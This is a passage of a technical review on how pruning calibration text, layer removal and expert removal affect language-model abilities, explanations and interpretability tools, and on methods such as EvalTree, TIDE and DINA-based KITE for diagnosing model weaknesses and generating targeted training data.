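The benefit also depends on how much the developer prunes. At 30% sparsity, the model retained 97.9% in total with the mixture, only 4.6 points more than with C4. At 50% sparsity, it retained 62.1% even with C4, more than at 60% with the mixture. A developer who can run a slightly larger model may therefore gain more by pruning less than by using better calibration text. With Wanda at 40% sparsity, the mixture's total was 82.7%, below Wikipedia alone (83.9%) and GSM8K alone (83.6%). The claim in the paper's abstract that the mixture beats every single source is therefore true at 60% sparsity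 but not in general.

### Predicting which text will work

Developers could avoid a lot of trial and error if they could judge a calibration text before pruning. Xu and colleagues measured six properties of their 15 sources and compared them with retention on each ability under both pruning methods, for a total of 48 comparisons. Only one relationship remained after they corrected for the few that would look meaningful by chance. Under Wanda, the more a text repeated the same four-word sequences, the less general ability it preserved (a rank correlation of −0.79). Texts that were hard for the model to predict also seemed to favour general ability, and predictable ones maths or code, but these relationships were not significant after the correction.

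A method based on both properties has the model write its own calibration text, for developers who lack suitable collections. The model writes samples for each of the four abilities. The method discards those that are too easy or too hard for the model to predict, then picks 32 per ability with as little repetition as possible. At 60% sparsity under SparseGPT, total retention on LLaMA-3.1-8B was 57.1% with the generated text, close to the 58.8% with the mixture of real text. On Qwen2.5-7B, retention was slightly higher with the generated text, at 75.8% against 74.0%.

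Covering all four abilities accounted for only part of the improvement. An earlier method, in which the model writes text without dividing it by ability, reached 46.7% on LLaMA. Dividing the text by ability and choosing samples at random reached 49.2%, and choosing them with the filter added another 7.9 points. The filter still depends somewhat on outside text, because Xu and colleagues set its limits by measuring published collections such as GSM8K.

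### How averages hid the losses

Most simply, an average misses a loss when none of its tests measure the affected ability. Four of the calibration texts gave accuracies within 2.85 points of each other when averaged over the two commonsense tests, so a researcher who ran only those tests would have concluded that the choice of text hardly mattered. But code retention with the same four texts ranged from 0.4% to 52.3%.

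Guessing makes those two tests even less sensitive. The unpruned model averaged roughly 80% on them, and guessing would give about 37.5%, so a pruned model should rarely retain much less than 47% of the original score, however badly it is damaged. Xu and colleagues report that LLaMA retained 20.4% of its commonsense performance after magnitude pruning, which is less than half of what guessing should produce. That figure looks like an error, although the comparisons between calibration texts do not depend on it.

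An average over all abilities can still mislead, because gains in one can cancel losses in another. With Wanda at 60% sparsity, calibrating on C4, Wikipedia, GSM8K or MetaMath gave total retention between 34.0% and 34.9%. But general retention differed by up to 7.2 points between these texts, code retention by up to 7.1 and maths retention by up to 5.7. A developer choosing between them should compare the scores for each ability and decide which ability matters most.

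### Why the text matters more to SparseGPT

LLaMA's total retention at 60% sparsity varied across the calibration texts by 18.8 points under SparseGPT and by 4.4 points under Wanda. Under Wanda, retention was highest with the text that LLaMA had generated itself. Retention was just 3.8 points higher with the even mixture than with C4.

Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because SparseGPT also uses the text to adjust the surviving weights, while Wanda uses it only to choose which weights to remove. If the text contains no code, the adjustments may reproduce the layer's behaviour on prose by degrading its behaviour on code. They add that the difference in spread is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

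Another possible explanation is that Wanda damaged LLaMA so much that the choice of calibration text could make little difference. With the even mixture, LLaMA kept only 14.7% of its coding ability and 15.8% of its maths ability under Wanda. Qwen2.5-7B kept more of both, and for that model the mixture's lead over C4 was 13.9 points under Wanda, compared with 23.9 under SparseGPT.

Results at 40% sparsity help separate the two explanations, because at that level both methods leave LLaMA with over 80% of its ability. Across seven single calibration sources, code retention varied by 19.4 points under SparseGPT and 7.4 under Wanda, and general retention varied by 16.2 and 4.1. For example, with MBPP's Python exercises as the calibration text, LLaMA retained 91.4% of its code ability and 76.5% of its general ability under SparseGPT, compared with 80.6% and 87.5% under Wanda. Heavy damage cannot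 explain that difference, so the adjustments probably make SparseGPT more dependent on its calibration text. A direct test would choose which weights to remove using one text and calculate the adjustments using another.

On LLaMA at 60% sparsity, SparseGPT's worst total (40.0%, with C4) was still higher than Wanda's best (38.5%), so Wanda is not the safer choice at high sparsity.

### Removing whole experts

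A study of a different kind of model, *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026), at first seems to contradict these results. The researchers pruned gpt-oss-20b, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. Each layer in this kind of model has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. The pruning method runs the calibration text through the model and searches for the group of experts whose combined output is closest to the full layer's. It then deletes the other experts and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

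The comparison used three calibration texts: C4, MATH (a collection of competition maths problems), and a private collection of Traditional Chinese text covering 26 subject areas. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Calibration text | MathQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 36.5 | 56.3 | 46.4 |
| MATH | 40.8 | 58.5 | 49.7 |
| C4 | 38.9 | 61.7 | 50.3 |
| Private text | 40.5 | 61.1 | 50.8 |

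Here C4 did slightly better on average than the maths problems, whereas in Xu and colleagues' study it came ten points behind MetaMath. In both studies, maths text gave the best result on the maths test, web text gave the best result on the general knowledge test, and the most varied collection had the best average. The studies differ mainly in how much the choice of text matters.

Several differences between the experiments could explain that. Salim and colleagues recommend keeping about three-quarters of the experts, and Xu and colleagues also found much smaller effects with light pruning. The expert method does not adjust the surviving weights, so it is more like Wanda than SparseGPT. There was also no test of programming, the skill that C4 harmed most.

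Results on the choice of calibration language fit this explanation. When Salim and colleagues removed a moderate number of experts, English calibration text worked about as well as text in the target language for all seven languages they tested. When they removed more, the models calibrated on English got worse faster than those calibrated on the target language.

All three pruned models scored higher than the unpruned one, which may mean that the tests did not bring out what the full model can do. The gaps between the averages are about one point, and Salim and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. The results show that general text can be good enough for light pruning, but not that it preserves untested abilities.

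### Damage that perplexity misses

Test scores show that a pruned model has lost an ability, but not what went wrong inside it. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) examines the internals of GPT-2 small, a 117-million-weight model, during the name-completion task that Hatefi and colleagues also used. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that does this, including "name movers" that copy the right name to the output.

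They removed either attention heads or feed-forward neurons, chosen by the size of their weights or at random. The table shows the results of removing 30% of them. Guessing between the two names would give 50%.

| Parts removed | Correct name | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 11.5 |
| Heads, chosen by size | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| Heads, random | 36.4% | 140.1 |
| Neurons, chosen by size | 17.7% | 74.6 |
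| Neurons, random | 35.6% | 102.1 |

Removing heads by size deleted most of the circuit. At 50% sparsity, the name mover heads were gone and the model's accuracy was 45.7%, close to chance.

Removing neurons by size left all 26 of the circuit's heads in place but made them work against the right answer. Before pruning, the name movers together raised the model's score for the right name, relative to the wrong one, by 3.58, but afterwards they lowered it by 1.10. One of them gave 65% of its attention to John, the wrong name, and 5% to Mary, the right one. An engineer who checked only that the heads were still there would have missed this. Perplexity was also a poor guide. The model with random heads removed had nearly twice the perplexity of this one but chose the right name twice as often.

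Accuracy does reveal the reversal in this case, despite Faumi and Sumanathilaka's further claim that accuracy hides it too. The model picks the right one of two names only 17.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a simple test of the task is enough to detect this without studying individual heads. Looking inside the model adds an explanation of where the wrong answers come from.

The random removals serve as a control, and importance scores do not always beat them. Choosing neurons by size gave better perplexity than choosing them at random, but worse results on the names task. It also did worse on a second task, in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than a given one. The model scored 0.2% on this task after losing 30% of its neurons by size, and 33.8% after losing the same share at random. However, the random method took an equal share from each layer, while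 the size-based method could take most of its neurons from a few layers, which may explain part of the difference. Each condition also used only one random draw.

The cause of the reversal is also unsettled. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute it to the loss of the neurons with the largest weights, which they think hold information about the names. But in their method section they describe removing the neurons with the smallest weights, which contradicts this explanation.

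They worry that pruning could similarly make a safety mechanism work against its purpose, for example in a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. They acknowledge that this is an extrapolation, because GPT-2 small has no safety training. The idea would be easy to test in a model that has such training.

### Explanations and confidence

Larger models can lose whole attention layers with little effect on accuracy. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with four to eight billion weights and 32 or 36 layers each. They compared each layer's input with its output and removed layers one after another, starting with those that changed their input least. In most cases, removing eight layers lowered accuracy by less than six points. Removing feed-forward blocks does more harm. In earlier work that they cite, removing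 eight attention layers from Mistral 7B lowered its average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.7%, while removing eight feed-forward blocks lowered it to 53.4%.

Tropeano and colleagues then asked whether explanations of the pruned models' answers were still accurate. Their two explanation methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, alter the input text many times to estimate how much each word contributed to an answer. To check an explanation, they deleted the words it ranked highest:

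comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the top-ranked words

The score is the drop in the model's confidence when the words the explanation ranks as most important are deleted, averaged over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of words. If confidence falls from 90% to 40%, the score is 0.5, and the deleted words mattered to the prediction. A score near zero suggests that the model was relying on something else.

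Accuracy was a poor predictor of these scores. Removing eight attention layers from Llama-2 7B reduced its accuracy on BoolQ only from 77.7% to 76.5%, but reduced comprehensiveness under LIME from 0.28 to 0.11. By the paper's count, explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method.

Some of that decline may occur because a pruned model is often less confident to begin with, so deleting important words can't lower its confidence as much, rather than because the explanation is worse. The measure can also be erratic. Removing one layer from Llama-3 8B lowered its comprehensiveness on BoolQ from 0.38 to 0.09, but with four layers removed it was 0.34. Accuracy stayed at about 82% throughout. A result from one level of pruning could therefore be very misleading.

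People reading the explanations might not notice a problem, because the top-ranked words matched those that human annotators had marked as relevant about as well as before pruning. This evidence is limited, since four annotators each marked eight texts per dataset and often disagreed, but it is a reason not to judge explanations by how sensible they look.

The last thing Tropeano and colleagues measured was whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right. This is also known as calibration, but has nothing to do with the calibration sets used in pruning. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

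expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model gives every answer with 80% confidence and gets 60% right, the error is 0.2. Pruning increased this error in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were mostly Qwen models classifying texts as positive or negative, where confidence and accuracy fell together. A developer who uses confidence to decide which answers a person should check needs to measure calibration error again after pruning, even if accuracy has not changed.

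### Whether sparse autoencoders still work

Researchers who built tools for interpreting the original model may also want to use them on the pruned one. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) studied this for sparse autoencoders in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a model's activations using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature has a meaning people can understand, such as "this word starts with S". The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the original activations accurately from as few features as possible.

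Pruning changes the activations, so an autoencoder trained on the original model may misread them. Gupte and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse its reconstruction can get. In its simplest form,

error after pruning ≤ error before pruning + (1 + L) × ε

Both errors are root-mean-square averages. L is the maximum change in the autoencoder's output per unit change in its input. ε measures how far pruning moves the activations, and ε² is the per-token average of the reconstruction error that SparseGPT is designed to minimise. Wanda only approximates that error and magnitude pruning does not use it, so the theory suggests that autoencoders should work best after SparseGPT and worst after magnitude pruning.

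Existing autoencoders were tested on four models pruned to 50% sparsity. The table gives averages for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Predictions preserved | Unwanted link removed | Only the target concept affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

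For the first column, Gupte and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checked whether the model's predictions stayed the same. The other two columns test whether switching off chosen features has the intended effect, such as breaking a link between gender and profession, or removing one concept while leaving others alone. After magnitude pruning, the autoencoder still does well on the first test, but by the other two it has lost more than half of its usefulness for changing the model's behaviour.

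As expected, magnitude pruning did the most damage. But autoencoders generally worked better after Wanda than after SparseGPT, the reverse of what the theory suggests. The proof gives only an upper bound on the error, so this result does not contradict it.

Gupte and colleagues write that on the last two measures Wanda and SparseGPT stay within 15–25% of the unpruned model, but their own averages show larger losses. With SparseGPT, the middle-layer scores fell by 31% and 39%. Anyone who uses an autoencoder to control a model should therefore retest it after pruning, with the same kind of intervention they use for control. Training a new autoencoder on the pruned model might solve the problem, but Gupte and colleagues did not try that.

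### Repairs based on a diagnosis

The loss of coding ability in LLaMA-3.1-8B is the clearest case of a diagnosis leading to a repair. Testing abilities separately showed that the model lost almost all of its coding ability when it was pruned with C4 as the calibration text. Xu and colleagues then added code to the calibration text and pruned the original model again, rather than repairing the damaged one. Retention on code rose from 0.4% to 52.3%, which still left nearly half of the coding ability missing. The overall improvement carried over to the held-out benchmarks.

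Gupte and colleagues tried to reduce the damage from pruning by using internal measurements. Their autoencoders had deteriorated most in the middle layers, although pruning disturbed the outputs of those layers less than the outputs of other layers. They concluded that damage from earlier layers was affecting the middle ones. So they pruned the first layer to only 20% sparsity, raised sparsity steadily to 60% by the start of the middle layers, and kept it there for the rest. Compared with pruning every layer to 50% sparsity, this lowered Gemma-2-2B's perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT.

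Those are large improvements, but a perplexity of 98 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 98 equally likely tokens, so it was probably still badly damaged. Perplexity also doesn't show which abilities the new schedule preserved. And sparing the early layers might have helped regardless of what the autoencoders showed. A method called OWL already varies sparsity between layers, based on how many unusually large activations each one has. Comparing the new schedule with OWL at the same average sparsity would show whether the autoencoders added anything, but Gupte and colleagues leave that for future work.

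## Turning test failures into a profile of weaknesses

Xu and colleagues could see that pruning had destroyed LLaMA's coding ability because they had sorted their tests by ability beforehand. Most benchmarks don't come sorted like this. A developer usually has a few thousand questions, each marked right or wrong, and has to work out what the wrong answers have in common. Language models can do this cheaply, but they may convincingly describe weaknesses that the tested model doesn't have.

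### How EvalTree builds a profile

EvalTree, the method of Zeng and colleagues, arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree, with broad abilities near the top and narrower ones further down. It has four stages:

1. Annotate: GPT-4o mini reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase describing the skill required.
2. Embed: a second model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
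3. Cluster: an algorithm called K-means divides the questions into groups with similar numbers. It tries every number of groups from two to ten and keeps the division with the clearest separation. It then divides each group again in the same way, until no clear division remains.
4. Describe: working up from the bottom of the tree, GPT-4o mini summarises the phrases beneath each group in a single phrase.

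None of these stages uses the tested model's answers, so the same tree can be used for many models. The developer then calculates a model's accuracy in each group. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 49.1% in the group on trigonometry in geometric figures.

To decide which groups are weaknesses, the developer sets an accuracy threshold, τ. A binomial test then asks how often a model with a true accuracy of exactly τ would do this badly by chance. If the model got c of a group's n questions right, the probability is

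p = sum over k from 0 to c of C(n, k) × τ^k × (1 − τ)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. EvalTree treats the group as weak if p is below 0.05. With τ at 60%, a group of 20 questions is weak if the model gets 7 or fewer right, and a group of 100 is weak if it gets 51 or fewer right. An accuracy of 49% is therefore enough evidence in a group of 100 but not in a group of 20.

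EvalTree searches the tree from the top down. It reports a group only if the group is weak and all its direct subgroups with at least 20 questions are weak too. Suppose a model is weak at algebra overall, but does well on basic operations and badly on abstract algebra. EvalTree doesn't report "algebra" but looks further down, where it can report "abstract algebra". It doesn't search inside a group it has reported, so no question counts towards two weaknesses.

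### Checking the profiles

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two methods that produce a flat list. TextDiff prompts a language model with 50 questions that the tested model failed and 50 that it solved, generates 20 possible weaknesses, and keeps those with the lowest accuracy. QualEval uses a language model to list 20 abilities for the whole benchmark, assigns each question to two of them, and keeps the abilities with the lowest accuracy.

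Nobody knows a real model's true weaknesses, so Zeng and colleagues simulated a model whose weaknesses they had chosen. They wrote ten, such as using geometry to calculate probabilities, and set the model's chance of solving each MATH question to

P(correct) = 0.7 × 0.2^m

where m is the number of those weaknesses that the question involves. The model therefore solves 70% of ordinary questions but only 14% of those involving one weakness. Each method then produced a profile of ten weaknesses from the simulated results. In the table, precision is the share of the questions covered by the profile that involve a true weakness, recall is the share of the truly weak questions that the profile covers, and F1 combines the two.

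| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.479 | 0.945 | 0.636 |
| QualEval | 0.349 | 0.998 | 0.518 |
| EvalTree | 0.706 | 0.808 | 0.754 |

The flat methods, TextDiff and QualEval, covered nearly all the true weaknesses because their descriptions were broad. One true weakness was the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. EvalTree named the formulas, TextDiff named polynomials and their roots, and QualEval named equation-solving in general. Several of the ten weaknesses were this narrow, which favors EvalTree. TextDiff also cost about 20 times as much to run as EvalTree, and QualEval about 8 times as much.

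Zeng and colleagues also placed new questions from several benchmarks into trees they had already built. Accuracy on the new questions in weak groups was generally below τ. A later comparison was less favourable to EvalTree. In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on four benchmarks, using 1,500 questions from each to find weaknesses and another 1,500 to check them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlation between EvalTree's ranking of weaknesses and the ranking on new questions was 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.6 but 0.21 for GPT-5.4 and 0.10 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that EvalTree's weak groups fit the first set of questions and do not carry over to new ones.

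That conclusion is too strong. Chen and colleagues treated the order of EvalTree's weak groups as a ranking, but EvalTree lists them in the order it searches the tree, not by severity. DeepSeek probably was weak in those groups, since its accuracy there, apparently measured on the new questions, was still 12.05 points below its overall accuracy.

Chen and colleagues' own method, TIDE, uses the tested models' results to build the tree. At each step, a language model proposes ten ways to divide the questions, and TIDE picks the one that best forms groups in which each model performs consistently but the models differ from one another. Its rankings on MMLU-Pro correlated with those on new questions at 0.80 to 0.94. But a stable ranking doesn't guarantee a useful diagnosis. When they picked divisions at random, the correlation in one test hardly changed (0.93 against 0.94), while the accuracy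 gap between the weak groups and the whole benchmark shrank from 13.59 points to 1.53.

### Estimating skills with the DINA model

A question may need several skills, and a wrong answer doesn't show which one is missing. Educational testing has a model for this called DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It starts with a table, the Q-matrix, that lists the skills each question needs. It assumes that a student either has a skill or doesn't, and that

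- a student with every skill the question needs answers correctly with probability 1 − s
- any other student answers correctly with probability g.

Here s is the chance of a slip and g is the chance of a lucky guess. Take a question that needs one skill, with s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, and a student who is equally likely to have the skill or not. After one wrong answer,

P(has the skill | wrong) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11.

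A right answer would have raised the probability to about 82%. If the question needs two skills, and the student has an independent 50% chance of having each, a wrong answer lowers the probability for each skill only to 36%, because the other skill may be the missing one. If other questions have already shown that the student has the second skill, the same wrong answer lowers the probability for the first skill to 11%. More can therefore be inferred with DINA from the full pattern of right and wrong answers than from the failures alone.

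*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses DINA in a training method called KITE. A language model tags each training question with the skills it needs, and DINA estimates which skills the tested model lacks. The tested model then writes 2,000 new questions aimed at those skills and answers each one ten times. KITE sets aside the questions whose answers agree most, which are probably too easy, and those whose answers agree least, which are probably too hard. It keeps 500 of the rest, with answers checked by GPT-5 mini. Each round retrains the original model on all the data collected so far.

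The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on four maths and science benchmarks after five rounds. Self-Instruct has the model write new questions without a diagnosis. CDS targets weaknesses found by a similar diagnosis but doesn't filter its questions by agreement.

| Model | Original | Human-written data only | Self-Instruct | CDS | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 71.79 | 72.86 |
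| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 60.90 | 61.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 47.63 | 48.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 44.57 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 58.39 | 59.19 |

KITE did best with every model, but its lead over the human-written data alone was at most one point. Luo and colleagues consider the improvement robust only on GSM8K and claim no significant improvement on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

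Self-Instruct is the fairest control because it adds the same number of new examples. CDS beat it by 0.3 to 0.9 points, which suggests a small benefit from diagnosis, but CDS did no better overall than human-written data. Removing the weakness profile from KITE had a larger effect, lowering Llama-3-8B's average from 45.2% to 43.2%, slightly below the original model. Neither comparison shows that DINA itself was necessary. To show that, Luo and colleagues would have to replace DINA with a simple pass rate for each skill and keep everything else the same.

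Luo and colleagues describe the skill scores as a "structured heuristic", not a calibrated measurement. No expert checked the language model's tags. Researchers normally estimate s and g from the answers of many students, but KITE diagnoses one model at a time, so they fix both at 0.1.

Those fixed values can produce very overconfident scores. Suppose 100 questions each need only one skill, the same for all of them, and the starting odds are even. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the model has the skill by nine, and each wrong answer divides them by nine. A model that gets 51 right has a 98.8% probability of having the skill, and one that gets 49 right has a 1.2% probability. Such scores may be good enough for deciding what to practise, but they measure change poorly. Luo and colleagues use them to argue that ordinary synthetic data makes a model's strong skills stronger and its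 weak skills weaker, and some of that contrast may come from this exaggeration. They did not diagnose the models again after KITE, so it isn't clear that the skills it targeted were the ones that improved.

### Why the lowest score is usually too low

Any method that picks out the lowest scores also picks out bad luck. In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 100 abilities, with 30 questions for each. The model's true pass rate is 60% on every ability, so it has no particular weaknesses. Its observed pass rates still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

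√(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) ≈ 0.089, or 8.9 points.

The lowest of 100 such scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, which is close to 38%. If the developer tests that ability again with 30 new questions, the model will probably score about 60%, an apparent gain of about 22 points without any training. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A developer who trains the model between the two tests will probably credit the training for the gain.

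A longer list of weaknesses has the same problem. The ten lowest abilities would average about 44%, so they would appear to gain about 16 points. In a real model, abilities differ, so a low score partly reflects a real weakness. If the true pass rates had a standard deviation of ten points around 60%, an ability that scored 38% would have an expected true rate of about 48%. The developer would still see a gain of about ten points even if the model had not improved.

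Significance tests still produce false weaknesses when many abilities are tested. With τ at 60%, a binomial test would flag any ability with 13 or fewer right answers out of 30, which would produce about five false weaknesses in the invented example. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for the number of tests, and they leave users to allow for this when choosing τ.

The best remedy is to choose the weak abilities with one set of questions, then measure the model on a fresh set both before and after training. In the invented example, the false weakness would already be absent from the measurement before training. A matched control also helps, because its score on the chosen abilities rises by the same illusory amount.

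Requiring more questions for each ability reduces this problem. With 100 questions instead of 30, the lowest score in the example would be about 48%. Chen and colleagues require at least 100 questions in every group when they build a tree, while EvalTree can report a group of only five questions.

The developer can also correct for multiple tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests. With 100 abilities, it flags only those with 8 or fewer right answers out of 30, and the chance of even one false weakness falls to about 2%. But it also misses more real weaknesses, and would flag an ability with a true pass rate of 35% only 22% of the time, compared with 87% without the correction. The uncorrected test may be better for choosing training data, because a false weakness only wastes some examples. A developer who wants to publish a claim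 about a particular weakness needs the correction or, better, a retest on fresh questions.

Comparisons between models have the same bias. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 differ by 3.3 points overall on BBQ, a test of social bias, but by 25.6 points in one group of questions. They present this as evidence that TIDE reveals differences that the overall score hides. But the overall gap is a weighted average of the group gaps, so the largest group gap can never be smaller than the overall one, and chance alone would usually make it larger.

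### When the grader is wrong

If the grader keeps making the same mistake, it can create a false weakness, and adding fresh questions only makes that weakness look more certain. Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems in each of two topics. The grader rejects 2% of the right answers in the first topic but 20% in the second, where the answers are formulas that can take several equivalent forms. The model scores 88% and 72%, so the second topic looks like a weakness.

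When a language model grades a test, its verdicts can differ greatly from what actually happened. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, studied 630 records of attacks on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software. The success rate according to a language-model judge differed from the rate in real execution by 73 to 100 percentage points. Where developers can run the code or check the result of an action directly, they have a much safer basis for a diagnosis.

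Zeng and colleagues also use a language model as a judge to compare two models' responses to requests from real users. They run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, in case the judge favours the first one. However, their binomial test overstates the evidence because it counts the two verdicts as separate observations, even though verdicts on the same pair of responses will often agree.

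Human graders can mislead too. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses, EvalTree found a group of prompts on which GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models. The group's description was about inclusive and ethical communication, but 19.5% of its prompts were toxic, compared with 4.7% across the benchmark. When only one of the two responses to a prompt in this group was toxic, voters preferred it 86.8% of the time. GPT-4 ranked low largely because it refused to write such responses, so training away this apparent weakness would have made the model less safe. Reading a few dozen failures from each weak group before training can catch such mistakes.

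### From a failed topic to a cause

Even a correct profile may reveal little about why the model fails. EvalTree bases its annotations on the question and its correct solution, not on the model's wrong answer, so they can only identify the topic. A model that scores badly on trigonometry in geometric figures may not know the identities, may misread the description of the figure, or may make arithmetic mistakes, and each of these problems needs different training data.

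*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for the causes of failures in the wrong answers. A language model receives the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and correct answers from other models. It lists the steps or facts that a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer for each of them, and labels the first major error, because later errors often follow from it. The method then groups similar labels into categories, and it produced 17 from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common was faulty logical reasoning, and the second was leaving out something the question had asked for. Further training on the topic of the question may do little to reduce such omissions.

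The labels can be wrong. *CangjieBench* (2026), which tests programming in a little-used language called Cangjie, uses two labelling models from different companies and argues that their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two runs of the same model, though the two could still make the same mistakes. With one prompting method, the labels showed that 9–10% of the failures occurred because the tested model wrote its own main function, which clashed with the one in the testing program. This had little to do with knowledge of Cangjie, and a line in the prompt might fix it without any training.

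Li and colleagues separate such causes by labelling each question with the background information it supplies, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it, and the required answer format. If a model's failures cluster around strict answer formats across many topics, the format is a more likely cause than any of the topics.

Results from other models help distinguish one model's weakness from a question that is simply hard or has a wrong answer key. Saban groups questions by which of 18 models pass or fail them. Chen and colleagues say that TIDE also makes this distinction, because splitting a group that every model fails would not improve its score. But its scoring rule rewards creating such a group, since each model's results become more consistent on both sides of the split. A profile of one model could then report the group as a weakness, although every other model fails it too.

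A label is a guess about the cause of a failure until someone changes that cause and tests the model again, as Atta-Duncan did with units. For trigonometry, the developer could put the necessary identities in the prompt. If accuracy rises to the level of the model's other topics, the model was probably failing to recall the identities, and training on them may help. If accuracy stays near 49%, the developer should look for another cause before writing training data.

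## Fine-tuning on data aimed at diagnosed weaknesses

Suppose putting the identities in the prompt raises the model's accuracy on trigonometry. The developer then wants a few hundred problems that use those identities, with worked answers, and will usually have a stronger language model write them. The developer can show that the diagnosis helped only if the trained model scores higher than a matched control trained on the same number of new problems written without using the diagnosis.

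### From a weak ability to training examples

Most versions of the pipeline have five steps:

1. A language model writes new prompts that call for the weak ability.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, answers them.
3. A filter removes duplicates and other poor examples.
4. The developer fine-tunes the original model on the remaining examples.
5. The developer tests the result on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

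For each new question, Zeng and colleagues picked a weakness at random from EvalTree's profile. They gave GPT-4o mini the description of that weakness and five benchmark questions from the same group, and asked for a question that did not copy them. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also supplies descriptions of neighbouring abilities, which helps to keep the new prompts focused on the weak ability. *TableDreamer* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite order, first generating a wide variety of questions and then keeping those that the model answers badly.

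A student learns its teacher's mistakes too. Zeng and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini as the teacher, although it failed about half of MATH's problems on trigonometry in geometric figures. Many of its answers to new problems of that kind would probably be wrong, and Zeng and colleagues describe no step for removing them. Gupta and colleagues do filter their examples, but mainly for repetition. They measure how similar two prompts are by word overlap:

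similarity = words in both prompts / words in either prompt

If two prompts each have 20 distinct words and share 15 of them, their similarity is 15/25 = 0.6. This measure detects when a teacher keeps writing the same question, but not when it gives a wrong answer to an original one.

The last step needs separate test questions because the diagnostic questions have already shaped the training data. They determine which abilities look weak, and some serve as examples for the new prompts. Zeng and colleagues therefore diagnosed on 4,000 MATH questions and tested on another 1,000. Gupta and colleagues tested on entirely different benchmarks. The test in *IndustryLLM* (2026), a report by a team at Alibaba on a model for industrial purchasing, was less independent because the team used its own 2,049-question benchmark both to diagnose the model during development and to compare it with competitors.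 The report rightly labels that comparison a development diagnostic.

### EvalTree's 128 examples

Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on problems like those in MATH, and a DeepSeek coding model on problems like those in DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming. EvalTree found nine weaknesses in the first model and five in the second. The researchers generated 128 examples for each model. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test questions, with results for the trained models averaged over five training runs.

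| Model | MATH | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.70 | 29.20 |
| Trained on EvalTree's weaknesses | 52.42 | 36.90 |
| Trained on weaknesses from a different tree | 52.88 | 33.36 |

The paper's main claim is that EvalTree's data produced 2.5 times the gain of generic data on MATH. EvalTree's data added 3.72 points, so the generic data must have added about 1.5, bringing the score to roughly 50.2%. The diagnosis therefore added about 2.2 points, or 22 more correct answers out of 1,000. That is a useful gain from 128 examples, but much smaller than the ratio suggests.

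Zeng and colleagues also trained on real questions taken directly from the diagnostic set, again with answers from GPT-4o mini. Training on EvalTree's examples worked slightly better, which is more impressive than the first result because the real questions match the test questions more closely than any invented ones could.

The last row of the table comes from an experiment that built the tree with a different clustering algorithm, which always splits a group in two. The paper concludes that its usual tree works better. The usual tree leads by 3.5 points on DS-1000, but the other tree did just as well on MATH. So how the questions are grouped can matter about as much as the diagnosis, and a developer can't assume that the first tree is the best one.

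All these scores cover the whole test set, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models improved most on the abilities EvalTree had identified. It also doesn't show whether the models improved on other benchmarks.

### Keeping the questions a model fails

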